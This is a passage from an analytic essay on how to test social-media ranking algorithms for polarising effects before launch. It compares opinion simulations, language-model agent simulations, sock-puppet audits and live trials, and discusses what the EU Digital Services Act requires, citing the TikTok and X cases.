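If k is 0.5, the full launch has twice the effect of the experiment. For a tenfold effect, k would have to be 0.9, meaning that people adopt nearly all of any change in those they read. Cunningham's multiplier doesn't require k to be that high, because it also covers longer exposure and other differences. Treating more people wouldn't reveal k, because the treated and untreated groups would both move by the same extra amount and the difference between them would still be d. To estimate k, researchers would have to treat whole clusters of connected users and leave other clusters untreated.

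An analyst can test a simulation that forecasts a large effect by copying the experiment inside it, even though the real experiments may have been too short and too small to detect such an effect. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, and about one in 20,000 of them received the feed with less like-minded content. The analyst can give the new ranker to a few scattered agents, leave everyone else on the old one, stop after three simulated months and compare the two groups. The simulation must then show the same small effect as the experiment. If it shows 0.3 standard deviations, its estimate of d is wrong, however strong the network effects may be.

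If it passes, the analyst can apply the ranker to everyone and run the simulation for years. The experiment supports the first of those two results. The second also depends on k and on slow changes that nobody has measured, so the analyst should report the two results separately.

### What a null result can rule out

A simulation can match a null result because its agents hardly influence one another. For this reason, the frozen models that Moor-Smith and Carpentras obtained from survey data would reproduce every null result in the table. Still, a null result from a large experiment limits how fast opinions can move in a simulation that matches it.

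In an invented example, a conservative reader is at 0.8 on a 0 to 1 scale, with like-minded sources at 0.8, neutral sources at 0.5 and opposing sources at 0.2. If the confidence bound is 0.35, the reader ignores the opposing sources and moves towards the neutral ones. Nyhan and colleagues raised the neutral share of the feed by about ten percentage points, so the treated reader should end up closer to the centre than the untreated one.

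How much closer depends on μ, the fraction of the gap that one post closes. Participants saw roughly 260 posts a day. If about 7 per cent were political, as for the median Facebook user, they saw about 1,600 political posts in three months. The experiment ruled out a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, which is about 0.035 on this scale if opinions are evenly spread. To keep the two readers within that distance, μ must be about 0.001 or less, whereas theoretical papers commonly use 0.5. This estimate is very rough, but it shows how an exposure log and a survey of the same people can link a simulated step to real time.

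If the bound is 0.25, the same null result doesn't constrain μ, because the neutral sources are also out of range and the forecast is zero for any μ. A tolerant reader who changes slowly and an intolerant one who never responds to the neutral posts are both consistent with the experiment. If the sources' opinions stay fixed, the tolerant reader eventually ends up about 0.05 closer to the centre under the new ranker, while the intolerant one never moves. The difference could be much larger in a full population, where the sources' opinions can shift as well.

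### A test on experiments that have already happened

A simulation could be tested against experiments that have already been run. The most suitable pair is the like-minded-content experiment on Facebook, which found no change in opinion, and the feed-switching experiment on X, which found a change. A simulation in which opinions never change would match the Facebook result but not the X result. One that exaggerates the influence of posts would probably not match the Facebook result.

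1. Estimate people's starting opinions from the surveys taken before the change and the positions of posts or sources from the recorded feeds. Repeat this on several opinion scales.
2. Fit ε and μ to the Facebook control group only, and keep every combination that fits about as well as the best one.
3. Forecast the treated Facebook users' opinions for the same weeks, with the same share of users treated. The difference from the control group should be smaller than 0.12 standard deviations.
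4. Refit the model for X using only people who stayed on their usual feed, then forecast both switches. Turning the algorithm on should move opinions by 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and turning it off should have almost no effect.
5. Make the same forecasts with rival models, including one in which rankers have no effect, one in which people average everything they read and one in which distant opinions repel.

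The analyst could give the simulation the posts that participants saw, or have the simulated ranker choose the posts. The first option would test only the part of the simulation that represents people. It would also account for accidents such as the technical fault that briefly restored like-minded content to treated users' feeds on 2 and 3 November 2020, the day before the election and election day. The second would test the whole loop between ranker and users, which a forecast before release requires, so a model that passes only the first test isn't ready for that use.

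The data from the Facebook experiment are easier to use than those from the X experiment. Nyhan and colleagues have deposited de-identified data from the Facebook experiment, which included five survey waves, two of them before the treatment. In the X experiment, participants answered the policy questions only at the end, so an analyst would have to infer their starting opinions from party allegiance and other characteristics. Only 599 of them recorded their feeds at the end, and an analyst can't tell from a list of the accounts someone follows what those accounts' owners think.

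It may also be difficult for one model to reproduce both results. Opinions did not detectably change on Facebook when like-minded content fell by 17.5 percentage points, but they moved on X when the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts by only 2.5 points. The X survey covered events in the news, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and people may change their minds about these more easily than about long-standing issues. The newly followed activists may also have had influence out of proportion to their number. A bounded-confidence model could represent the first explanation with a higher μ for new issues and the second with a rule for following accounts, but each addition makes it easier to fit both results after the fact.

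An analyst would need to extend the model to cover feelings about the other side, and could then compare its results with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The data and analysis scripts for that experiment are public under the title of the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Stray and colleagues collected a far larger record, with 196 million posts and comments that participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. The record covers computers but not phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and the last of the three surveys received only 3,739 responses.

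Everyone who runs such a test will already know the published results, and a modeller who knows that the measured effect was 0.12 can find settings that produce it. One safeguard is to publish the code, the fitted values and the pass mark before making any forecast, and to have a separate team score the results. A stronger safeguard is to forecast the results of an experiment that is still running.

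## Would language-model agents or limited live trials be a better test?

Bounded-confidence models leave out the tone of posts and people's feelings about one another. One alternative is to have a large language model simulate each user, so that agents can read posts and reply to them. Another is to test the new ranker on a limited number of real users.

### How language-model agents work

In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated Twitter debate around the 2022 Italian election with 100 agents. A language model plays each agent from a written prompt that gives a name, an age, a personality, a political coalition and the agent's current opinions on topics such as immigration and nuclear energy. In each simulated hour, the program activates some agents and shows them posts from a recommender.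 An agent can then post, reply, like something, or follow or unfollow someone.

When a simulated day ends, the program gives each active agent a record of its interactions and prompts it for its updated opinions. The agent's language model picks one of five labels for each topic, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed. This step replaces ε and μ, so no formula sets how far an opinion moves.

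The main advantage of language-model agents is that they can respond to a post's wording. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) showed a post favouring remote work to agents who opposed it, either in neutral wording or with a dismissive sentence added. The neutral version moved 53 per cent of the agents towards the post's position, and the dismissive version moved 27 per cent.

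A platform could also, in principle, run its actual ranking code on language-model agents, because they produce the posts, likes and replies that a real ranker takes as input. This gain is still hypothetical, since the simulations described here all use simple stand-ins for the ranker.

### What happens when the ranker changes

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested six changes to a small simulated platform in *Can We Fix Social Media?*. Its 500 agents had profiles from an American election survey and could post, repost and follow. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers. Before any of these changes, about 92 per cent of follows stayed within a political camp, and a tenth of users had at least three quarters of all followers.

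None of the six changes did much about the political separation:

- Showing strangers' posts in chronological order spread attention far more evenly, but it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.
- Favouring less-reposted content also spread attention, though by less.
- Favouring posts from the other party had little effect, because agents went on engaging with their own side.
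- Favouring posts that scored high for empathy and reasoning raised follows between camps from about 8 to 13 per cent.
- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding users' biographies, barely altered the network.

One of the five runs of the unchanged platform also reached 13 per cent, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the trouble may come from how social networks grow rather than from the algorithm, because it arose without one. But showing five popular posts from strangers is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological runs are better evidence for their conclusion, because they removed that ranking and the camps stayed just as separate.

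These results concern who follows whom, but Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, in networks of 100 agents. Without recommendations, the final variance of opinions was 0.64, and four recommenders raised it by between 0.05 and 0.12. However, agents with a recommender also received more posts. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of posts had been delivered, the increase shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

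A release test compares two rankers that fill the same number of places in the feed. When the four recommenders were compared this way, their results differed by at most 0.04, while repeated runs of any one of them had a standard deviation of about 0.15. Ten runs of each are too few to order them with any confidence.

Composta and colleagues found no such effect in the Italian simulation. They compared a feed of popular posts from followed accounts with a random selection, using two language models and two starting networks. Opinions drifted towards neutral in every combination. In the remote-work simulation, by contrast, moderate opinions became rarer even without a recommender.

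One set of language-model agents can become more moderate and another more extreme before the ranker has any effect. Rule-based simulations have the same problem, because the researcher's assumption about influence can decide the outcome. But a critic can change that assumption in the code, which is harder to do when it is somewhere in a language model's billions of parameters.

A language model's response to disagreement can be measured from outside the model. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues presented three language models, acting as readers, with every combination of author's and reader's opinion. Readers were most likely to change their opinion when the gap was between 0.4 and 0.6, and less likely beyond that, which resembles bounded confidence with a gradual fall-off. At the largest possible gap, GPT-4o-mini still changed its opinion 24 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 8 per cent.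 After a message from the opposite side, between 27 and 40 per cent of readers moved further towards their own side, depending on the model. In the Dutch experiment with sociology students, only 9 per cent moved away from the other person's opinion, although those pairs were not always on opposite sides.

### Profiles, prompts and models

A modeller also has to decide what kind of people the agents represent. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the personality mix of 100-agent populations across 991 runs, with a feed that favoured popular and like-minded posts. Populations with more varied personalities held more widely spread opinions but were less segregated into camps. Replacing the default mix with one based on published personality norms cut the variance of opinions by more than half, a far larger change than any of the recommenders produced in the remote-work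 simulation. Yet many modellers treat the personality mix as a background detail.

The results also depended on the wording of the opinion question and the choice of topics. Bin Tareaf's original question included each agent's last answer and the average position of the posts it had seen. Without this information, opinions became more extreme, though most of the personality effects kept their direction. Personality strongly affected opinions on gun control but barely affected those on immigration, so a test on immigration alone could have missed effects that were clear on other topics.

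The layout of a prompt can by itself change how language-model agents behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. They described the same strategic character in either a paragraph or a bullet list. With GPT-5.2, the bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same switch changed cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test using only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have suggested that layout was harmless.

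The layout test used a game rather than a feed, and Ye and colleagues did not repeat it in their simulation of a social network. In that simulation, they kept each agent's opinion fixed and looked at who interacted with whom. Changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference, but lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 54 to 57 per cent. Anyone comparing rankers this way would have to repeat the comparison with several prompts and language models, much as a bounded-confidence test needs many values of ε and μ.

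### What the simulations were checked against

Composta and colleagues made the most direct comparison with real data. They set their agents' politics and activity from Italian tweets, then checked whether supporters of each coalition replied to their own side as often as real users did. The typical correlation was high, but each was calculated from only four coalitions. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant, and about 91 per cent of the correlations were not significant. Replies between coalitions matched the real data less well, and patterns of toxic language matched worse still. The agents wrote coherent posts, but their tone and toxicity varied less than those of real users, which is a serious fault because tone is the method's main attraction.

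Composta and colleagues used a weaker check for the agents' opinions, comparing them with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people hold on to part of their initial opinion. The trends were broadly similar, but the agents' opinions jumped more abruptly, which is unsurprising with only five labels to choose from. Agreement with the Friedkin-Johnsen model is little evidence of how people behave, since nobody had shown that model was right about these voters.

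The other studies did less to check their simulations against observed opinions. Larooij and Törnberg checked that their platform reproduced well-known patterns, such as users following like-minded people and a small elite getting most of the attention. Bin Tareaf gave the agents a standard personality questionnaire, and their scores followed the intended traits closely. Bin Tareaf also repeated the main experiments with other models and with parts of the design removed. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues varied the network, the topic and the language model but used no human data.

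Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies. In 22 of them the main check was subjective, for instance whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other kind of check. Most of the 35 reported a single run. The review also notes that language models are trained on research about social media. Agents that form echo chambers may be reproducing what the papers describe, so a match with well-known patterns is weak evidence. That objection also applies to Larooij and Törnberg's own simulation. For studies of algorithms, they recommend checking how agents respond to exposure, what they share and whom they follow. A 2026 position paper, *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, likewise finds no consensus on how to validate such work.

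Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run of 100,000 calls to a language model would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model of June 2025 and $100 with a better one. A thousand runs would then cost $5,000 or $100,000. (Their review gives half a million dollars for the second figure, which seems to be a mistake.) Bin Tareaf's runs took roughly three minutes each on one consumer graphics card, while Composta and colleagues needed about eight hours per run on a supercomputer node with their larger model. A platform could afford any of these runs, but nobody has shown that such a simulation predicts how a ranking change affects people's opinions.

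### Measuring only what the feed shows

An auditor can avoid the question of how opinions change by measuring exposure alone. *ARTAI* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a platform for this, intended for regulators and outside auditors. The auditor defines groups of synthetic users, for example two groups with the same interests and slightly different viewing histories. These users click according to a simple rule, such as preferring whatever is at the top of the list. The recommender responds to the clicks, and trained classifiers sort its recommendations by subject. The report shows which kinds of content each group receives and how the mix changes over time. The paper describes a prototype built on a public dataset of short videos and presents no audit of a working platform.

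Automated test accounts, also called sock puppets, do something similar on the real service. A script logs in, follows a set list of accounts, clicks according to fixed rules and records the feed. To compare two rankers, an auditor could create pairs of accounts with the same follows and rules, and put one of each pair on the new ranker. If the new ranker showed right-leaning accounts twice as many insulting posts, the auditor would know within days. But outsiders need the platform's permission to test an unreleased ranker, and Ruan and colleagues note that the method is hard to scale to very large samples.

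Neither method can detect a change of opinion, because a script has no opinions. On Facebook, researchers cut like-minded content by a third and found no detectable change in attitudes, so a large difference in exposure does not prove harm. Exposure records are still valuable as simulation inputs.

### Releasing the ranker to some people first

A live trial needs no theory of influence. The platform gives the new ranker to a random 1 per cent of users, surveys them and a comparison group, and extends the release if nothing alarming happens. The surveys have to cover opinions and feelings towards the other side, which an ordinary A/B test of clicks doesn't measure. The trial has to run for months, and even then it will miss slow changes and effects that spread between users.

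To catch slow changes, the platform can keep a small random group on the old ranker for a year or more after launch, but by then everyone else already has the new one. The comparison group also reads posts by people on the new ranker, so the new ranker partly affects it too. And because platforms revise rankers constantly, the comparison measures the combined effect of a year's updates without showing which one caused any harm.

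Effects between users require a different kind of randomisation. Instead of assigning individuals, the platform divides its network into communities whose members mostly read one another, and gives the new ranker to half of the communities. Suppose, as before, that the ranker moves each user directly by d, and that users also move by a fraction k of the average change among the people they read. Let s be the share of their reading that comes from their own community. What they read from elsewhere is the same mixture for both groups and cancels out, so the difference D between treated and untreated communities is

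D = d + k · s · D, so D = d / (1 − k · s)

If the trial users are scattered, s is practically zero and the trial measures only d. If k is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the community trial measures 1.67d, much closer to the 2d of a full launch. Running both trials also gives an estimate of k. For example, if the scattered trial finds an effect of 0.03 and the community trial finds 0.04, with s at 0.5, then k is 0.5 and the full launch should produce 0.06. Any change in what journalists and politicians write might still appear only after the full launch.

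A live trial would have to be large. A simple comparison needs about 43,000 survey responses to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, as in the largest experiment with alternative rankers. Members of a community resemble one another, so each extra response from the same community adds less information. If the correlation within communities is 0.01 and the platform surveys 50 people in each, it needs about 64,000 responses from nearly 1,300 communities. If each community has 1,000 members and half the communities get the new ranker, about 640,000 people would receive it. Surveying the same people before the trial would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

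A live trial would expose its participants, most of whom wouldn't have volunteered, to the harm it is meant to detect. Stopping the trial may not undo that harm, because people may keep following accounts the ranker led them to, as happened on X. But launching without a trial exposes every user. The objection to a trial is strongest when evidence that is easier to gather already points to harm, for instance if test accounts show a surge of threats and insults. The platform should then fix the ranker before running a trial.

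### Comparing the methods

| Method | Outcome measured | Time horizon | Effects between users | Data needed | Usable before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-confidence simulation | Simulated opinions | Any, if steps can be converted into weeks | Included, by an assumed rule | Opinions, exposure, estimates of ε and μ | Yes |
| Language-model agents | Simulated posts, follows and opinions | Usually days or weeks of simulated time | Included, as the language model plays them | User profiles, sample posts, human responses to check against | Yes |
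| ARTAI | Content recommended to synthetic users | Many simulated sessions | No influence on opinions | Content, behaviour data, the ranker | Yes, with access to the ranker |
| Automated test accounts | Content shown to scripted accounts | Days to months | None | Accounts and clicking rules | Only if the platform gives access |
| Trial on scattered users | Behaviour, opinions, feelings | Weeks to months | Mostly missed | Random assignment, surveys | Before full release |
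| Trial on whole communities | Behaviour, opinions, feelings | Weeks to months | Captured within communities | The same, plus a map of who reads whom | Before full release |
| Long-running comparison group | Behaviour, opinions, feelings | A year or more | Mostly missed | Repeated surveys, the old ranker kept running | No |

A limited live trial is the better test for opinions and dislike of the other side, because it is the only method here that measures them in people before the full launch. Language-model agents are not yet a substitute, but they could become useful for finding problems that a trial should look for, such as a ranker that rewards sneering replies.

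The simple bounded-confidence model is fast enough to use as a first screen, with live trials reserved for the rankers it flags, but no one has shown that it is right more often than chance. A pass would be almost no evidence that a ranker is safe, because the model can't represent hostility at all. A warning might result only from setting ε to 0.26 when the correct value was 0.28.

A bounded-confidence model makes more sense as a baseline for richer simulations. A researcher can measure how often language-model agents change their opinion at each distance between opinions, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues did, and put that curve into a numerical model where influence falls off gradually. Both simulations then run the same two rankers from the same starting opinions. If they agree on which ranker is more polarising, the agents' conversations have added nothing to that comparison, and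 the researcher can use the numerical model, which takes less computing, to try thousands of other settings. If they disagree, the researcher can remove tone, replies and memory one at a time to find which one is responsible, and then test that feature on people.

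## What would a standard pre-release test require, and does the law ask for one?

The EU duty to assess risks before a major launch doesn't prescribe a method, so a platform could try to meet it with a bounded-confidence simulation, a live trial or a few pages of reasoning. Regulators have begun to challenge weak assessments, though their main findings so far concern illegal goods and mental health.

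### The duty in Article 34

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The article, reprinted in full in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lists four groups of risks, one of which covers actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. For every risk, a platform must consider how the design of its recommender systems contributes and take account of differences between languages and member states.

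The article doesn't mention polarisation. It requires platforms to consider the severity and probability of each risk, but prescribes no measure, time horizon or model. In its second report on systemic risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, cites a recital that sets a general standard. Platforms should use the best available information and scientific insights, and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. A simulation would be unlikely to meet that standard if nobody had checked its forecasts against real people.

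Platforms must send each assessment to the European Commission and their national regulator as soon as they finish it. According to the Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, they have until three months after they receive that year's audit report to publish it, and can remove confidential passages if they justify each removal. The public may therefore first read a pre-launch assessment many months after the launch.

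### Does a new ranker count?

Article 34 defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical impact". A completely new recommender would probably qualify, but a cut in the weight of a reply from 5 to 0.5 is harder to classify. The Commission's summary in the Q&A refers to new functions likely to have "an impact", without the word "critical". Many routine ranking updates would qualify under that looser reading, but only the wording of the Act is binding.

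A case against X may clarify what the law requires before release. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of adding functions from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had submitted a report on them before deployment. On the same day, the Commission extended an older investigation into X's recommender systems, which now includes the planned switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The Commission clearly expects X to assess such a switch, but its announcement mentions a separate pre-deployment report only for Grok's functions, so it doesn't settle whether a new ranker always requires one.

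The rule is also circular, because a platform may need to assess a change to find out whether its impact is likely to be critical. A fixed trigger would avoid this. The platform could run every new ranker on a stored pool of posts and test it fully if, say, more than five of the typical user's 35 posts changed, or if the share of hostile posts rose by a tenth. The second condition is needed because a ranker could replace only two posts per user and still make feeds much more hostile.

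### What platforms report about polarisation

The Board's second report, from July 2026, is based partly on the published risk assessments of 25 services. Its section on civic discourse covers false information about voting, attacks on public figures, voter intimidation and foreign manipulation, but has no separate entry for polarisation. Among the measures for social media, the report mentions simulation only for "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers against an AI system.

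The Board also warns that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes debate unpleasant or adversarial, because tolerating opposing views is part of civic discourse. Polarisation could still count as a risk, but a platform or regulator would have to explain why a given shift in opinions, or in dislike of the other side, damages public debate.

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared how platforms treated civic discourse and elections in successive rounds of assessments and found no substantive change in the round published in November 2025. Watolla's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) showed that platforms' severity ratings are hard to compare. In their 2024 assessments, Snapchat graded severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale.

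Watolla also criticised the Board's first report for listing safeguards without judging whether they work. That criticism still applies, because the Board again declined to name any measure as good practice. Watolla seems to have misread the Board, however, in complaining that it covered only risks that had already materialised. In the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board wrote that it was not presenting an overview of such risks.

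### What the TikTok case shows about assessments

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns "rabbit holes", which are long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The company can still contest the evidence, and faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue if the Commission confirms the breach.

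TikTok had identified the risk. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found that TikTok's 2025 assessment gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. TikTok's main safeguard breaks up runs of similar videos, but the company didn't state how much repetition it allows. It wrote only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

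Isola points out that TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Those figures can't show whether the safeguard works, because it acts on videos that don't break the rules. A platform would make the same mistake if it counted deleted hate speech as evidence that its ranker doesn't polarise people, because permitted posts can also polarise them.

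The Commission ran its own tests. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents. Officials said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm and that they keep their methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

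Testing for polarisation would be harder, because counting posts doesn't show whether anyone's opinion moved. The case also provides no limit that a polarisation test could use. The first final decision on the duty to assess risks, against the online marketplace Temu in May 2026, concerned illegal products. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes the Act's record on elections in Romania, Germany and Poland as sobering, and stresses that the system relies on platforms assessing themselves.

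### Researchers' access to data

Independent researchers could check a platform's forecasts if they had its exposure logs. Article 40 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* lets researchers study publicly visible data, such as posts, and apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator can require the platform to provide what they need for research on systemic risks. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets.

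The Commission's detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. Their recitals give individual exposure histories and the results of A/B tests on features before deployment as examples of data that researchers can request. Researchers would need these records to test a simulation against past ranking changes. Access is less useful for stopping a harmful launch, because researchers have to know what to request and wait for approval, while a platform may change its ranker the following week.

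The same article gives regulators the more direct power to require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems.

### A possible protocol

A credible test would need roughly these steps:

1. **Fix the outcome and the tolerable effect.** Before running the new ranker, the testers write down a limit. For example, after a year the average opinions of left- and right-leaning users may be at most 0.01 further apart than under the old ranker, on a 0 to 1 scale.
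2. **Calibrate on exposure logs.** The testers estimate the confidence bound ε, the convergence rate μ and the other inputs from users of the current ranker. They keep every combination that fits about as well as the best one.
3. **Backtest on past ranking changes.** The simulation forecasts the effect of earlier updates for which the platform has randomised comparisons and opinion surveys. It has to beat the no-change baseline, which here means a forecast that the update made no difference.
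4. **Run both rankers on the same simulated population.** The testers also run the old ranker against itself and include a deliberately divisive ranker. The test should find no difference in the first comparison and a clear one in the second.
5. **Vary the assumptions.** They repeat the comparison with different parameters, opinion scales and rules of influence, including rules under which distant opinions attract or repel.
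6. **Publish the range.** The published results include the settings under which the new ranker looks worst.
7. **Check after release.** Surveys during a staged release show whether the forecast was right, and the result joins the backtest for the next ranker.

When the testers run both rankers on the same population, they should also use the same random numbers, for instance to decide who logs in when. Chance then affects both runs in similar ways. Suppose the final gap between the camps has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. With independent runs, the difference between two rankers has a standard deviation of 0.028. If shared random numbers produce a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, that falls to 0.009, and the testers need a tenth as many runs for the same precision. The saving shrinks near a transition from one opinion group to two.

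The backtest is likely to be the hardest part. Testers need about 20 past changes with a known effect to tell whether a simulation that gets the direction right four times in five is better than a coin toss. A coin toss would get 15 or more of the 20 right only 2 per cent of the time, while such a simulation would do so 80 per cent of the time. Few platforms are likely to have surveyed opinions during 20 ranking changes. Testers can use published experiments for a retrospective test, but there are only a handful.

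With the limit set at 0.01, the testers could read the simulated differences like this:

| Extra gap under the new ranker, across all accepted settings | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.004 to 0.006 | Below the limit under every setting | Staged release with surveys |
| −0.004 to 0.020 | Depends on the assumptions | Small live trial before any wider release |
| 0.012 to 0.030 | Above the limit under every setting | Redesign the ranker and test again |

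If the simulation failed its backtest or couldn't detect the deliberately divisive ranker, the testers shouldn't use the table at all.

Article 34 requires platforms to consider both severity and probability. The simulated range indicates how severe the effect might be, but the share of settings that exceed the limit isn't a probability. Platforms would have to estimate the probability from the test's record on earlier rankers.

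The check after release has its own risks, especially if the update is meant to protect people. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes intended to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who later took his own life. This doesn't show that withholding the changes caused his death, but a platform should decide in advance what evidence would make it end such a comparison early.

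### How many warnings would be false

Suppose a platform develops 100 candidate rankers and 10 of them are harmful. A test catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other 90. It flags 8 harmful rankers and 18 harmless ones, 26 in total, so fewer than a third of its warnings are correct. It passes the other 74, including 2 harmful ones, so a pass lowers the chance that a ranker is harmful from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

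The proportion of correct warnings depends heavily on how many candidates are harmful and how often the test flags harmless ones:

| Harmful rankers per 100 | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Total flagged | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 26 | 31% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 12.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 21.2 | 8% |

A regulator that banned every flagged ranker in the original example would block 18 harmless rankers to stop 8 harmful ones. If flagged rankers went to a live trial instead, the platform would run 26 trials rather than 100, a useful reduction if the test works as well as assumed.

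Those accuracy figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured them for any polarisation test. Even 20 past changes might not be enough to estimate what share of harmful rankers the test catches. If only two of the 20 had been harmful and the test caught both, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent.

### Who should run it, and how a platform could cheat

The platform has the ranker, the logs and the engineers, but it also wants to launch. It could get a pass without falsifying any data:

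- It could set ε so high that the simulated population reaches consensus under either ranker.
- It could set μ so low that hardly anyone's opinion moves.
- It could measure polarisation by the variance of opinions, which can only fall in a strict Deffuant model.
- It could stop the simulation before the camps have had time to separate.

The deliberately divisive ranker helps guard against all four, because settings that hide the effect of a new ranker will usually hide the effect of an obviously bad one too. The protection is only partial, since a platform could choose settings that expose a crude ranker but miss a subtler one.

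A platform could also submit variants of a harmful ranker until one passes. The test in the example passes a harmful ranker 20 per cent of the time. If engineers submitted five slightly different versions and each had that chance independently, at least one would pass 67 per cent of the time. Real variants resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the testers should still record every attempt. Article 34 already requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and to hand them over on request.

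A simpler way to game the test is to split an update into small releases. If each release may widen the gap by up to 0.01, twelve releases could widen it by 0.12 in a year. Testers can prevent this by comparing every release with both its predecessor and the ranker that was in use at the start of the year.

A sensible arrangement would have the platform run its code on its own secure computers while an outside team sets the parameter ranges, random numbers and pass mark. The regulator could keep a few simulated populations hidden from the platform, much as the Commission keeps its methods for testing TikTok secret. The outside team could publish everything else and replace the hidden populations after using them. Auditors could check the records, but platforms pay for their own audits under the Act, so auditors alone are a weak safeguard.

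### The privacy cost

An opinion model takes people's opinions as input, so to run one on its actual users, a platform would have to estimate the political views of millions of people, most of whom never stated them. EU data protection law prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The estimates would also be dangerous if they leaked, and the platform could misuse them to target political messages.

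Testers could calibrate the model on volunteers who agree to share their exposure logs and answer surveys, then generate an artificial population with a similar spread of opinions. But volunteers may be more political or more trusting than other users. The artificial population also needs a realistic pattern of who reads whom, but a detailed copy of the real network can identify people even without names.

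The platform could instead add random noise to each person's opinion score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the distance between two people's scores has a typical error of about 0.07. That is more than three times the difference between confidence bounds of 0.26 and 0.28, which lead to opposite forecasts in the Deffuant model. Analysts who know how much noise the platform added can partly correct for it if they have more data.

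### How much polarisation is too much?

A stricter limit also takes a larger trial to check. A simple live comparison needs about 3,100 survey responses to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. It needs about 12,600 for an effect of 0.05 and 314,000 for 0.01. A regulator that set the limit at 0.01 would rely almost entirely on simulations, because few live trials would be large enough to detect a breach.

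The limit also has to apply to each member state separately. Suppose a new ranker widens the gap between political camps by 0.2 in a member state with 1 per cent of the platform's EU users, and changes nothing elsewhere. The EU average would rise by 0.002, which is within a limit of 0.01. Article 34's requirement to consider individual member states is a good reason to reject a single EU-wide figure.

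Existing trends can help people judge a limit, but they don't determine what it should be. By Cunningham's estimate for the United States, a limit of 0.03 standard deviations would let a single update add about a year's growth in affective polarisation. Some people would find that far too lax, while others would accept it in return for a feed that shows more political news.

Less polarisation isn't always better, either. A campaign against a popular but unjust law will divide opinion, and a ranker that buried the campaign's posts would score well on the test. The testers should also report whether the new ranker reduces the reach of minority views. The Board makes a related point when it says that measures to protect civic discourse must respect the right to share and receive information on politically sensitive topics.

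Each platform currently sets its own limit, as TikTok did for repetition. The European Commission could recommend one in guidelines, as it recommended election measures in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). But officials who decide how divided voters may become have a conflict of interest, because a quiet opposition benefits whoever is in power. An elected parliament has a better claim to decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Independent testers could then turn that decision into a numerical limit for each platform before they see the new ranker.
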